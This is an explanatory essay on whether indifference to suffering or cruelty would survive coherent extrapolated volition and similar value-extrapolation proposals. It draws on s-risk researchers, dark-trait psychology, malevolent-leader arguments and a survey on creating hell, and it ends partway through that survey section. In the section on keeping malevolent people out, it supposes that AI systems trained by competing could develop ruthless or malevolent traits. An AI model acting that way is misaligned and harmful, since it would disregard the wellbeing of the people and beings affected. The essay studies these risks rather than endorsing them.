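# Could cruelty and indifference to suffering survive the extrapolation of human values? The arguments of suffering-focused researchers

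## What it means to extrapolate values, and who doubts that the result would be kind

Extrapolated values, which some writers call idealized preferences, are what a person or group would want after learning more, thinking longer and resolving inconsistencies. An AI powerful enough to shape the long-term future would need a goal, and people's present wishes would be a poor one because many of them rest on mistakes and they often conflict. Some proposals would therefore have such an AI serve people's extrapolated values instead. Researchers who work on preventing suffering on an astronomical scale doubt that those values would always be kind. They worry that people might remain indifferent to some kinds of suffering however long they thought and, separately, that some people might go on wanting others to suffer.

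### Yudkowsky's proposal

The best-known proposal is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky 2004) starts with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and must pick one of two boxes. Fred guesses box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his volition, because Fred would choose box B if he knew the facts. A helper who gave Fred box A would be following his decision, but Fred wouldn't get the diamond.

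CEV applies the same reasoning to much larger gaps. The AI would model a person's mind and work out what they would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the person they wish to be, and had a longer shared history with other people. Whether the result is moral depends largely on the wish to be a better person. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred decides to murder Steve and tells himself that Steve is a danger to others. The AI's model shows that Fred simply hates Steve, believes hatred never justifies killing, and would be horrified at his earlier self if he hated less. Fred's volition excludes the murder because he already holds a standard that condemns it. The case would be harder if he had examined his hatred and approved of it.

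Yudkowsky would extrapolate the values of every living human. He argues that programmers deserve no larger vote than anyone else, and that a procedure favouring one group would give the others a reason to fight over the AI. Animals get no vote. In a later Arbital page, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, he reasons that extrapolated humans can still choose to protect animals if they would want that on reflection, whereas giving animals votes from the start could make a mistake permanent. Artificial minds that do not yet exist get no vote either, so they and animals would depend entirely on the goodwill of the humans who vote.

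"Coherent" means that the AI acts only where the extrapolated wishes of many people agree. This differs from a majority vote, since a strong and settled wish of 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak and confused wish of 60%. Yudkowsky also wanted the AI to require less agreement for preventing an outcome than for bringing one about, which would help a compassionate minority block a terrible outcome. But in the same paper he gave these rules a smaller role, because he had come to think they could make the programmers' first choices too hard to undo. He recast CEV as a starting procedure for finding out what arrangement humanity wants. That arrangement could then replace CEV if necessary, and it might or might not keep the minority's veto.

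### What if most people are not kind?

Yudkowsky raised this objection himself. To a reader who thinks other people are "rotten bastards", he replies that anyone making this complaint must be picturing something nicer, and that this picture comes from a human mind. Extrapolation is supposed to work through a person's capacity to recoil from a bad outcome. That is a fair reply to someone who thinks kindness has no source in human nature, but it leaves open how many people would recoil.

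He then supposes that only 20% of people are nice, or would become nice when extrapolated. The other 80% would be too selfish to vote for their own torment, but they might still pass a rule that lets anyone with enough computing power create innocent minds and torture them, since it would not harm the voters themselves. Yudkowsky called this "a real possibility" under CEV as he then understood it. He doubted that most people have no wish to be better, but he called his own grounds for doubting it "worthless reasoning".

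Even so, Yudkowsky refused to write kindness into the procedure. He thought that programmers who fixed the answer in advance would be taking over the world, and he expected that if he wrote down ten inalienable rights, he would get at least three wrong. He did allow an off switch. The programmers could decline to go ahead, or appoint a "Last Judge", a tolerant person who looks at the predicted outcome and answers yes or no. But a judge might reject a good future, because good futures may also look shocking. Yudkowsky points out that many Americans of 1800 would have been appalled by the America of 2000, partly because of ways it had improved.

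His more hopeful argument is that the wishes of groups who hate each other cancel out, while the wishes of people who love everyone are compatible and add up. This is a reason to expect that feuds would drop out of humanity's CEV. It is much less reassuring about victims who have no vote, because when a population agrees in ignoring them, there are no opposing hatreds to cancel.

Yudkowsky gives a fuller answer on the later Arbital page, where he suggests that a long talk about what revenge does to civilizations could change an avenger's mind. He also considers a more pessimistic case, in which 90% of people would, on any reasonable extrapolation, endorse a world where they had rights themselves but could create artificial people and hurt them. As a remedy, he proposes that the AI compute everyone's CEV, then compute the CEV of the project's contributors and give them a yes-or-no vote on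 the first result. If they reject it, the AI recomputes everyone's CEV, leaving out the parts of people's extrapolated wills that would disregard others if those people held unchecked power. The contributors vote again, and a second rejection shuts the AI down. This remedy assumes that the contributors are the kind ones, an assumption that David Althaus and Tobias Baumann's 2020 essay on malevolent actors calls into question.

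Small minorities with intense wishes present a further difficulty. Yudkowsky expects that a small group of vegans could protect animals under CEV, because they would care intensely and most other people would gain little from hurting animals. In a 2023 note, he accepted a point from Thomas Cederborg, a critic of the proposal, about a case in which a minority's intense wishes would harm everyone else. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had suggested combining values through a kind of parliament, whose members bargain knowing that a randomly chosen member becomes dictator if they fail to agree. Suppose that 1% of people sincerely want to create hell for everyone else, and that hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. Under the random draw, everyone else faces a 1% chance of −100 and a 99% chance of at most +1, so their expected value is at most −0.01. They would do better to give all resources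 to the 1% in exchange for being spared. Yudkowsky agreed that this was more than enough reason to reject the random-dictator starting point. Other ways of combining wishes may avoid the problem, but a designer would have to show that they do.

### CEV, the long reflection and intent alignment

Later writers also speak of the CEV of a single person. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Alignment*, for instance, described a one-person version of CEV, without the "coherent" part, in which an AI does what its user would have wanted. If the user's cruelty survives extrapolation, nobody else's wishes can cancel it in this version.

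Intent alignment is a less demanding goal than extrapolating values, because an intent-aligned AI does what its user currently wants, whether or not the user has reflected on it. Anthony DiGiovanni leads conceptual research at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a British charity that studies worst-case outcomes from advanced AI. In *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, DiGiovanni writes that aligning AI with human intent appears neither sufficient nor necessary to prevent astronomical suffering.

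The long reflection is a proposed period in which humanity deliberates about its values before taking irreversible steps. People would do the thinking themselves, over years or generations, so no machine would need to predict their conclusions. The proposal depends on people delaying those irreversible steps. DiGiovanni warns that if settlers leave for distant parts of space before collective reflection has gone far enough, the distances between their civilizations could make it very difficult to coordinate later on any moral priority.

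Suppose the director of a food company orders an AI to cover a newly settled planet with crowded chicken farms. An intent-aligned AI builds them. An AI that follows the director's own CEV might conclude that she would be ashamed of the crowding if she understood what the birds felt, but would still want the meat, so it builds roomier farms. An AI that follows the CEV of humanity might find that a small minority objects strongly to the farms while most people care little where their meat comes from, so it grows meat from cells. During a long reflection, nobody builds any farms until people have argued the question out. These results depend on what we assume about the people involved, and if the director would feel no shame on reflection, her CEV also yields the crowded farms.

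### S-risks and the researchers who study them

Lukas Gloor and Althaus defined s-risks in 2016 as "risks of events that bring about suffering in cosmically significant amounts". In *A typology of s-risks* (2018), Baumann sets the threshold at several orders of magnitude more suffering than exists today, which excludes present-day factory farming.

Baumann sorts s-risks by how they arise. In an incidental s-risk, suffering is a by-product of some other aim. The agents responsible either do not care about it or would prefer to avoid it but will not make the sacrifices that would require. They might, for example, try to learn something by running vast numbers of simulations that contain minds able to suffer. An agential s-risk arises when an agent wants to cause harm and tries to. Natural s-risks, such as wild animal suffering on many planets, can arise without any powerful agent. Baumann's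 scenarios are informed guesses, and he does not claim that they are the most likely.

Much of this work draws on suffering-focused ethics, a family of moral views that give primary or special importance to preventing suffering. In *The Case for Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2016), an essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Gloor imagines a traveller who can either bring a million happy beings into existence on an empty planet or fly to another planet and rescue a thousand beings from misery. Many people would go to the thousand first. Most views in the family are pluralistic and also value things other than the relief of suffering. Some are stricter and hold that no amount of good can make up for an increase in the worst kinds of suffering. In *Suffering-Focused Ethics*, Vinding (2020) argues that extreme suffering is an overriding ethical priority, starting from the case of a passer-by who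 could, at no risk, help a person in torment inside a house.

The writers form a small circle. Brian Tomasik, a former data scientist, has published more than a hundred pieces on his website, Essays on Reducing Suffering. He advises the Center on Long-Term Risk and the Center for Reducing Suffering. Magnus Vinding and Baumann co-founded the latter, a non-profit, according to its own material. Baumann, once a quantitative trader, wrote the book *Avoiding the Worst*, according to the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Team* page, and is a trustee of the Center on Long-Term Risk. Vinding, who has a degree in mathematics, left the Center for Reducing Suffering in 2026 to do independent research, as he explains on his *About* page. Gloor writes on ethics and the foundations of morality. Althaus studies the motives behind atrocities, including in *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, a later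 joint work. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Team* page currently lists neither Gloor nor Althaus.

These researchers share a concern about suffering but not a single doctrine. In his sequence *Moral Anti-Realism*, Gloor defends moral anti-realism, roughly the view that there are no moral truths independent of what people value. A reader can share his worry about suffering without accepting that view. A reader can also share it and support ethical reflection. On its *About us* page, the Center on Long-Term Risk, a charity, says it wants careful ethical reflection to guide civilization as far as possible. Someone can want this and still doubt that reflection would make everyone kind.

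### Four attitudes to suffering

"Unkind" covers several states of mind, and extrapolation might affect them differently. One is indifference to suffering, which means giving it little or no weight. A farmer who crowds hens to make eggs cheaper is indifferent in this sense, because he would be just as content if the hens felt nothing.

An interrogator who tortures a prisoner to get a name uses cruelty as a means. He has no use for the prisoner's pain once he has the name. Baumann describes the same logic on a larger scale, when one side in a war threatens to cause the worst outcomes it can to make the other yield.

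Sadism is the enjoyment of suffering for its own sake, as when a man torments a cat because he likes watching it suffer. Offering him another way to reach his goal would not help, since his goal is the cat's pain.

Retributivism is the view that the suffering of wrongdoers is good in itself because they deserve it. A widow might want her husband's killer to suffer in prison even if it deterred nobody and gave her no pleasure. She would change her mind if the prisoner were proved innocent, whereas a sadist would have no reason to. Baumann uses the word more loosely to mean vengeance for real or perceived wrongs, which includes anger that isn't based on a considered belief about what anyone deserves.

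## Indifference: suffering as a by-product of extrapolated values

A food company's director might crowd chickens because it is the cheapest way to produce meat, even though she does not want them to suffer. Suffering-focused researchers worry that this kind of indifference could survive extrapolation and guide a much more powerful civilization. Their worry rests on three premises: that people give little weight to the suffering of some minds, that reflection would not necessarily increase this weight, and that powerful technology could multiply the processes that harm such minds.

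### Minds that count for little

Factory farming is evidence for the first premise. In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, Brauner and Grosse-Holz count three to four farmed land animals and about 13 farmed fish for every living human. They estimate that 93% of farmed animals live on factory farms, in conditions that probably make their lives not worth living. They point out that people built these farms because they like meat, not because they like hurting animals.

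Minds that differ more from ours may fare worse. Adrià Moret's *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning* cites psychological research showing that people care more about those who are close and similar to them. Digital minds, if they can exist, would be further from us than hens are. Mogensen's *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* raises the possibility that our treatment of animals is a bad sign for digital minds, which we might see mainly as tools. Ordinary people are capable of this kind of neglect. Vinding's essay *A virtue-based approach to reducing suffering given long-term cluelessness* calls indifference to suffering a serious vice, but a more common one than sadism or cruelty.

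### Why reflection might not help

Extrapolation should correct ignorance. Someone who eats fish because he thinks they feel nothing may stop once he learns that they do. The effect of extrapolation on someone who already knows is less clear. In *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, Tomasik (2011) observes that many brilliant people know what eating meat does to animals but don't care enough to stop. He uses this to argue against the hope that a superintelligence would discover the moral truth and therefore behave well. He doubts that there is such a truth, and he sees no reason why a mind that found it would have to care.

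In Yudkowsky's example, Fred's volition excluded murder because Fred already believed that hatred never justifies killing. A meat-eater may hold no comparable belief about hens. If so, he could learn every fact about them and find no conflict with anything he values.

Still, the behavior of today's meat-eaters is weak evidence of what they would value after extrapolation. Most have never thought about the matter for long, and CEV is also based on what they would want if they were more like the people they wish to be. Tomasik is fairly hopeful about CEV. He expects that if reducing suffering really were the most compelling moral view, others would come to see this, perhaps after experiencing extreme suffering under controlled conditions to judge how bad it is. He adds in a footnote that what compels his idealized self might not compel someone else's, so differences in values may remain. He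 worries more that nobody will carry out CEV, because whoever gains power will ignore everyone else's wishes.

Moret is more pessimistic, but he too claims only a non-negligible chance that extrapolated humans would neglect other sentient beings. The second premise is therefore a claim about what could happen, and nobody has shown that it is likely.

People can also care about suffering and accept it anyway. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) argues that people with nearly any plausible value system would want to avoid s-risks. But it notes that classical utilitarians, who weigh happiness and suffering symmetrically, might accept astronomical numbers of suffering individuals if this were unavoidable in creating even more happy ones. If reflection led people to that view, they could fully approve of letting the suffering happen.

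### How technology could multiply the harm

Sotala and Gloor cite published estimates that a single star could support 10²⁵ minds and that humanity could eventually settle tens of millions of galaxies. If just one in a billion of the minds around one star lived in misery, that would be 10¹⁶ minds, more than a million times the number of people alive today.

Tomasik describes several ways this could happen. Settlers might spread wildlife to other planets, and most wild animals die painfully soon after birth. Scientists might simulate evolution on many kinds of planets, or an AI might rehearse wars in enough detail that the simulated soldiers suffer. Large computations might also rely on "suffering subroutines", small programs that learn from something like pain. Tomasik's personal estimate is that there is about a 70% chance that space colonization by humans or their descendants would cause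 more suffering than it reduces, not counting any happiness it would create. His main reason is that life on planets captures a tiny fraction of the energy stars give off, so a civilization that harvested more could run vastly more minds.

Gloor has argued that an AI with no concern for suffering would create suffering minds for even a slight gain in efficiency, while a compassionate one would run fewer or coarser simulations and accept slightly less efficient robots. He also sees a danger in getting human values almost right. Humans tend to value the creation of new minds, so an AI that shared this value but had too narrow a definition of suffering might fill the universe with minds whose pain it ignored, such as insect-like digital minds. This harm would come from fixing the definition too early, and more reflection might prevent it.

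### How much concern is enough?

A small calculation can illustrate indifference. Suppose a process yields 100 units of something an agent wants and contains 10 units of suffering, while a humane version yields 99 units and contains none. If the agent gives each unit of suffering a weight *w*, it values the harmful version at 100 − 10*w* and the humane version at 99. It picks the humane version only if *w* is greater than 0.1.

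Now suppose that better technology raises the humane yield to 99.99. The gap is then 0.01, and any weight above 0.001 is enough.

| Weight on suffering | Value of harmful version | Choice if humane version yields 99 | Choice if humane version yields 99.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 95 | Humane | Humane |
| 0.05 | 99.5 | Harmful | Humane |
| 0 | 100 | Harmful | Harmful |
| −0.1 | 101 | Harmful | Harmful |

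The agent in the second row cares a little about suffering, so it switches to the humane version once better technology makes the gap small enough. The agent with zero weight picks the harmful version however small the gap becomes. The agent with negative weight wants the suffering and would accept a lower yield to get it. It would choose the harmful version even if that yielded only 98.5 units and the humane version yielded 99.

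Running the process a trillion times multiplies both the suffering and what the agent gives up to avoid it by a trillion, so the agent's choice stays the same. That choice depends on the size of the gap relative to the suffering, and on whether the agent recognizes that the process contains a mind. If the agent sees only a 1% chance that it does, the expected suffering falls from 10 units to 0.1, and even with the smaller gap the agent must again give suffering a weight above 0.1 to avoid the process.

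### Would our descendants share our considered values?

Brauner and Grosse-Holz offer the most developed case for optimism. They compare the preferences of future agents with the preferences we would hold after idealized reflection. The two sets are parallel if future agents value what we would value, orthogonal if they value things we would regard as neutral, and anti-parallel if they value exactly what we would think bad. If our descendants care about moral reflection, they will have more time, knowledge and intelligence for it than we do, and perhaps machines that let them feel what other beings feel. This should push their preferences towards parallel. If their values drift instead, they are much more likely to end up with unrelated preferences than with opposite ones, because there are so many possible preferences.

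That is a reasonable argument against expecting widespread cruelty, but a much weaker one against expecting indifference, because an agent with orthogonal preferences gives suffering no weight. Brauner and Grosse-Holz acknowledge that harmful side-effects could be devastating if future agents are indifferent to beings we would care about, and that these beings could greatly outnumber the agents in power.

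They answer that even a little concern for sentient "tools" could make a large difference, as the second row of the table shows. They also argue that some future agents would deliberately create very happy minds, whose happiness could outweigh the suffering that other agents cause by accident. They conclude that space colonization looks good on most views that judge the future by the welfare of the beings in it, though not on an overwhelming majority of them. In a separate model that projects today's world into space, the result is positive if they weight each animal by its number of neurons and negative if they use the square root of that number, which gives small animals more weight. Whether the future looks good can therefore depend on how much small minds count, and humans care least about those minds.

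In a detailed reply, DiGiovanni accepts that we should aim at our reflected preferences and that future people will probably be better informed about ethics than we are, but denies that this makes the future good overall, because any civilization that survives and spreads is likely to favour existence and the spread of life. Those preferences produce suffering even when they are idealized versions of our own. DiGiovanni also imagines someone in 1921 who predicted that moral progress would prevent any large increase in the suffering humans cause. Factory farming proved that prediction badly wrong, and artificial minds are even harder for humans to empathize with than animals are.

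Small probabilities matter in this dispute because the possible scale is so large. DiGiovanni supposes a one-in-a-million (0.0001%) chance that humans spread or simulate wildlife on the scale of a million Earths. That chance adds as much expected suffering as all the wild animals on a planet like ours experience.

The two sides also disagree about whether happiness can make up for extreme suffering. DiGiovanni defends views on which it cannot, and on those views the happy minds in the optimists' second answer do not offset the miserable ones. Whether indifference would survive reflection does not depend on this dispute, because a future could contain far more happiness than suffering and still include astronomical suffering that its rulers could have prevented with little effort.

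### Will kindness become cheap?

In *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection*, Althaus considers the argument that future technology will mainly serve people's selfish consumption. He finds this plausible but expects it to cause less suffering than some other risks would. He thinks most people care somewhat about animals, just not enough to give up meat. He hopes that kindness will require less sacrifice in the future, because technology could make such trade-offs much easier.

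A commenter replied that technology could just as easily make new cruelties tempting. For instance, the most effective way to align AIs might be to brainwash them or subject them to painful stimuli. Factory farming itself came from technology that made meat cheaper but its production morally worse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that hens on pasture yield 60 units without suffering, while a crowded shed yields 100 units with 10 units of suffering. The shed yields 40 more units, so a farmer would stay with the pasture only if he counted each unit of suffering as worse than losing 4 units of yield. Cultured meat may one day close this gap, but other inventions can open new ones.

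Althaus agreed that there are no strong reasons to think technological progress improves people's morality. He added that altruists could bargain with people who are merely selfish, for example by giving them resources in return for training AIs with methods that are slightly less efficient but involve much less suffering. Such bargains could work even with people who give suffering zero weight. With a gap of 0.01, an indifferent agent would accept any payment larger than 0.01 units. An agent with a weight of −0.1 would want more than 1.01 units, about a hundred times as much.

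The commenter's objection refutes the idea that kindness automatically comes to require less sacrifice, but not the point about bargaining. Bargaining requires altruists who know about the suffering and have something to offer. If an AI follows only one indifferent person's CEV and that person controls everything, nobody can make such an offer.

### Would an optimized process contain minds at all?

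Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, goes further. In a 2026 essay, *Vladimir Putin’s CEV is probably not that bad*, he argues that people who worry about suffering subroutines underestimate how far optimization would go. In his view, the ideal cow for producing meat would be a non-sentient mass of muscle and fat cells, or more likely something resembling a factory. He thinks suffering probably exists because it served a purpose in evolution, and that a mind built from scratch for another purpose would not inherit the machinery for it.

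If Habryka is right, the version without suffering would yield more, not less as the example assumes, and even an agent that gave suffering zero weight would choose it. This makes his reply stronger than Althaus's hope, since it doesn't require the agent to be kind.

Suffering may be useful for more than survival in the wild, which weakens Habryka's argument. Moret points out that natural selection, itself an optimization process, produced suffering, plausibly because suffering helps guide behaviour. An AI that needs to control many complex internal processes might find the same solution. Habryka may be right that better designs exist, but nobody yet knows whether the most efficient learning systems can suffer.

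The cow example also fits some purposes much better than others. Someone who wants meat has no use for the cow's mind, but a scientist studying how animals behaved on a particular planet may need to simulate their minds accurately, including their fear and pain. The same goes for the detailed war simulations that Tomasik describes, and for people who want to fill a planet with real wildlife because they find it beautiful. In these cases, a process without minds would not give people what they want.

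Habryka also argues that even if the best process did involve suffering, "cosmically minuscule amounts of caring-about-suffering" would be enough to avoid it. He thinks people with intact minds are unlikely to lack such caring completely. This is the small-weight argument again. It works where the best process is only slightly better than one without suffering and the person's concern extends to the mind in question, but someone who cares deeply about dogs may give no weight to a subroutine.

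### Moret's remedy

Moret proposes *sentientist* coherent extrapolated volition, which would directly take into account the interests of all sentient beings, including animals and any digital minds that come to exist. Their protection would then not depend only on humans caring about them.

Moret defends the proposal with an analogy to an AI that extrapolates only the wishes of the chief executive whose company built it, or only the wishes of men. After ideal reflection, men might care about women's interests as much as their own, but we would still reject the plan because the risk that they would not is too great. Moret thinks standard CEV takes the same kind of risk with every sentient being that is not human, and that the risk is greater. To show why, he imagines a world where men had kept everyone else in unbearable conditions and killed most of them before adulthood, as humans do with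 farmed animals. We would trust men's extrapolated wishes even less in that world.

Yudkowsky would give animals no vote because extrapolated humans could still choose to protect them, and because a mistake about whom to include could be permanent. Both reasons count against this proposal. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, whom Moret also cites, adds that it would be hard to justify building an AI that cares more about animals than humans do.

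The analogy with men answers Yudkowsky's first reason, since the same reasoning would justify leaving women out. It doesn't answer the concern about permanence, which applies whether designers include programs or leave them out. Including a vast number of programs that feel nothing may sacrifice the interests of beings that do feel, while programs that can suffer but are left out would depend on whatever weight humans end up giving them. Moret calls his reasons pro tanto, meaning other considerations could outweigh them, and he does not think it is completely clear which proposal would be best to attempt in practice.

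## Malevolence: dark traits, the wish to punish, and who gains power

An indifferent ruler would give up a harmful process as soon as a humane one worked slightly better, but a ruler who wanted others to suffer would accept worse results to keep it. The danger from such rulers depends on how many people want others to suffer and on how often those people gain power. Much of the evidence comes from psychologists who study four personality traits known as the dark tetrad.

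### The four traits and how psychologists measure them

In *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, Althaus and Baumann (2020) define malevolence using the four traits of the dark tetrad. Machiavellianism is a readiness to manipulate and deceive others for one's own ends, with little regard for morality. Narcissism is an inflated sense of one's own importance, with a need for admiration and a lack of empathy. Psychopathy combines boldness, callousness and impulsiveness with a lack of guilt. Sadism is the enjoyment of others' suffering. Althaus and Baumann call people malevolent if they have at least some of these traits to a very high degree. Milder forms are common. Many people, for example, flatter their superiors or enjoy a political opponent's mishap.

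Of the four dark traits, only sadism means wanting suffering for its own sake. A Machiavellian official might ruin a colleague to get the colleague's job, and a psychopath might cheat a pensioner out of her savings without caring how she feels.

However, the traits tend to occur together. *The Malevolent Side of Human Nature* (2017), a meta-analysis, found substantial correlations among narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy, and somewhat higher levels of all three in men. German and Danish researchers later studied a wider set of traits, including sadism and spitefulness, and found that a person with one is likely to have others, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Psychologists define 'the dark core of personality'*. The psychologist Morten Moshagen and colleagues use the term "Dark Factor" for what the traits share.

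Most measurements of dark traits come from questionnaires. A person reads statements such as "It is hard for me to see someone suffering" and marks each from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Researchers reverse the scores for kind statements, so that a higher number always means a darker answer, and then take the average. But people can lie, and a clever person who wants a powerful job has good reason to.

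Clinicians often assess psychopathy with a 20-item checklist. Some items concern cruelty, manipulation and lack of guilt, while others concern impulsiveness and poor planning. Althaus and Baumann think the most dangerous people score high on the cruelty items and low on the impulsiveness items. Such people control themselves well enough to stay out of prison and away from therapists, so psychologists rarely study them.

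### How common are these traits?

*What is malevolence?*, a later post, gathers prevalence estimates for the general population, mostly from Western democracies. For psychopathy, it relies on Sanz-García and colleagues (2021), who combined 16 samples totalling 11,497 adults and estimated a prevalence of 4.5% (95% confidence interval 1.6% to 7.9%). Studies that used the 20-item checklist give only 1.2%, but critics say this tool puts too much weight on criminal behaviour.

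Trull and colleagues (2010) found a 6.2% rate of narcissistic personality disorder among 43,093 American adults when they required five of nine symptoms, with at least one causing trouble at work or in social life. If every symptom has to cause distress or impairment, the rate in the same sample drops to 1%. A meta-analysis by Winsper and colleagues (2020) gives 1.9%. The estimates vary this much partly because the traits lie on a continuum, and researchers have to choose where a disorder begins.

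Neither diagnosis shows how many people want others to suffer. A public dataset of more than 37,000 people's answers to the 16-item Dark Factor questionnaire is a closer measure.

| Statement | Darker answer | What it may indicate |
|---|---|---|
| I would like to make some people suffer, even if I went to hell with them | 16.7% agree | Sadism or a wish for revenge |
| I would take a punch if someone I disliked got two | 21.1% agree | Spite |
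| Hurting people would make me very uncomfortable | 11.8% disagree | Callousness |
| It is hard for me to see someone suffering | 11.4% disagree | Callousness |

*What is malevolence?* treats agreement with the first statement as a sign of sadistic preferences towards at least some people. That may be too quick, because a woman who agrees might be thinking of the man who abused her and feel no pleasure at anyone else's pain. Revenge is a fairly common motive. In a 2021 German survey, about 12% of people agreed that they take revenge when they suffer a serious wrong.

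The post defines malevolence as a tendency to disvalue other people's well-being or to fail to value it. This definition is broader than Althaus and Baumann's and includes indifference. The post estimates that about 3% of people who took the Dark Factor survey online gave worrying answers. Given the broader definition, this is not an estimate of how many are sadists.

### Althaus and Baumann's argument

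The argument of the 2020 essay runs roughly as follows:

1. Malevolent people often rise to power.
2. Malevolent leaders have caused enormous harm.
3. Advanced technology would let such leaders cause far more harm, and perhaps rule forever.
4. Therefore, reducing their influence is valuable for the long-term future.

The conclusion also assumes that workable ways of reducing their influence exist.

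The evidence for the second premise comes mainly from three dictators. Stalin gave detailed instructions for torturing his victims and ordered their loved ones to watch. Mao took pleasure in watching torture, according to Chang and Halliday's biography. After the failed attempt on his life in 1944, Hitler ordered his men to hang the plotters with piano wire and film their deaths. His minister Albert Speer recalled that Hitler watched the film repeatedly. All three dictators were also responsible for millions of deaths.

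These cases show that people with sadistic traits have held enormous power, but not how much of the killing resulted from those traits. Althaus and Baumann acknowledge that historians may notice dark traits in leaders who did great harm and overlook them in leaders who did good. They also think fanatical ideologies have plausibly mattered much more than leaders' personalities. They defend their focus on personality by pointing out that Khrushchev and Gorbachev broadly shared Stalin's ideology but caused far less harm. However, both men also governed a more settled country than Stalin did, so character may explain only part of the difference.

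The third premise is more speculative. Past tyrants eventually died, and rivals or foreign armies limited them while they lived. Althaus and Baumann ask readers to imagine Hitler or Stalin with an aligned AI and the ability to upload his mind and become immortal. If he controlled the whole world, nobody could restrain him. Even without total control, a malevolent leader might ignore warning signs in a race to build AI, or make threats that turn a dispute into a war.

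The essay does not discuss extrapolated values or what a dictator would want after long reflection. Its most relevant passages concern the people whose feedback shapes an AI, AI systems that inherit a malevolent person's values, and dictators who lock in their rule. All of these dangers can arise from what malevolent people want now, so they bear most directly on intent alignment. Althaus discussed reflection in later writing.

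### Does the climb to power favour cruel people?

A list of cruel dictators cannot establish the first premise, because it leaves out the rulers who were not cruel. Gaining power may mainly take competence. A would-be ruler needs patience, allies and self-control, and impulsive cruelty interferes with all three. According to *What is malevolence?*, people with the impulsive, antisocial form of psychopathy are more likely to end up in prison or homeless.

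Ambition can also lead people to kill on a mass scale without enjoying others' suffering. The Mongols killed vast numbers of people to build an empire, and European colonizers did so for land and wealth. Such a conqueror has little reason to torture people who have submitted, and might accept a compromise that gave him what he wanted.

However, scruples can be a serious handicap. Althaus and Baumann argue that where politics is violent, people reluctant to betray or murder tend to lose to people who are not. Dark traits may also help in more peaceful settings, because narcissists often make a good first impression and Machiavellians are good at long-term planning.

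The data give this second view some support. Sanz-García and colleagues found psychopathy in 12.9% of people in certain professional groups, including managers and executives, almost three times the rate in the general population. Maier and colleagues (2022) gave a short Dark Factor questionnaire to candidates for German state parliaments, who scored 0.5 to 0.7 points higher than German students on a five-point scale. But students differ from candidates in many other ways, and the result applies to people who seek office, whether or not they win. A study that followed 1,526 people over time found only a weak link between narcissism and supervising others at work.

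None of these results is specifically about sadism. Early studies linked sadism to a desire for dominance, but its overlap with other dark traits may explain that link. People who are ambitious, self-confident and untroubled by harming others seem more likely to gain power. There is much less evidence that enjoying harm makes people more likely to gain it, although some sadists may do so because they also have traits that help.

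Malevolent leaders could pose a serious risk even if most leaders were decent. If 3% of people were malevolent, and each were five times as likely as anyone else to reach the top, malevolent people would make up about 13% of leaders (15 of every 112). If five of these leaders, malevolent or not, each controlled a powerful AI, and their characters were independent of one another, the chance that at least one was malevolent would be about 51%.

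How leaders gain power also matters. Althaus and Baumann name several people who rose within autocratic regimes and governed relatively well, including Marcus Aurelius and Juan Carlos I of Spain. Earlier rulers had chosen both men as heirs, so neither had to fight for power. Revolutions plausibly favour ruthless people, and democracies more trustworthy ones.

Power may also make people crueller, which could produce many cruel rulers even if cruel people were no more likely than others to gain power. Screening candidates would miss those who become cruel later, but courts and elections could still restrain them.

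### Keeping malevolent people out

Screening is central to Althaus and Baumann's proposals, and it would require a test that a skilled liar cannot beat. They suggest interviewing former colleagues, checking backgrounds thoroughly and perhaps using brain scans to detect pleasure, or a lack of distress, at the sight of someone in pain. A trusted test could provide shared evidence about a candidate, whereas today an accusation of psychopathy is easy to dismiss as slander.

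The same test could do harm. Governments might use it to brand their opponents as psychopaths, and even honest testers would make mistakes. Suppose a test catches 90% of malevolent people and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. If 30 of 1,000 candidates are malevolent, the test flags 27 of them and about 49 others, so nearly two thirds of the people it flags are not malevolent.

Althaus and his co-authors are less hopeful about screening in *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, published in early 2026. They call most existing measures almost useless for this purpose, and doubt that there is enough time to develop better ones or that governments and AI companies would adopt them. They suggest that it might still be possible to screen the people who rate an AI's answers during training.

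In their 2020 essay, Althaus and Baumann also propose screening candidates for whole brain emulation, a hypothetical technology that would scan a person's brain and run a copy of it on a computer. They think it crucial to check the first people to be copied for malevolence, because those people could have enormous influence. They want the same care taken with anyone whose feedback guides a powerful AI.

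AI systems could develop malevolent traits, so keeping malevolent people away from AI may not be enough. Psychopathy and sadism presumably evolved in some humans because they were sometimes useful. If AI systems learn by competing with one another, ruthless behaviour might be useful to them too. Althaus and Baumann therefore want developers to design training environments that reward cooperation and trustworthiness.

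Their most controversial idea is that if parents begin selecting embryos for other traits, selecting against extreme dark traits would be important, though they don't advocate genetic enhancement itself. They think it is too early to campaign publicly for this, because past attempts to create a "better" kind of human led to atrocities and a government could use the technology to breed obedience. Supporting democracy and political stability is a safer way to keep malevolent people from power, though many others already work on it.

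### A survey about creating hell

People without dark traits can also want others to suffer. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* defines ideological fanaticism as absolute certainty, a division of humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and a willingness to use any means. The essay counts it as a major driver of eight of the ten worst atrocities since 1800. It estimates that 500 million to 1 billion people could count as fanatics today, using support for political or religious violence as a rough guide. Many have no unusually dark traits, and some would die for their cause, which a self-centred psychopath probably wouldn't do.

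Althaus and his co-authors surveyed 3,082 adults in six countries about extreme punishment. They kept the answers of 1,084 people who passed two attention checks, said they had answered honestly, gave a plausible age and avoided large contradictions between their percentages.

Participants rated three statements on a seven-point scale. One was that if hell did not exist, we should create it to punish all evil people with extreme suffering forever. Another was that the world should have a system that makes deserving people feel unbearable pain forever. The third was that the participant would create such a system if they could.

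People sometimes agree with dramatic statements without much thought, so the researchers also used a stricter measure. It counted only people who agreed with a statement, chose "forever" when asked how long the most evil people should spend in unbearable pain, and said in a separate answer that at least 1% of humanity deserves this.

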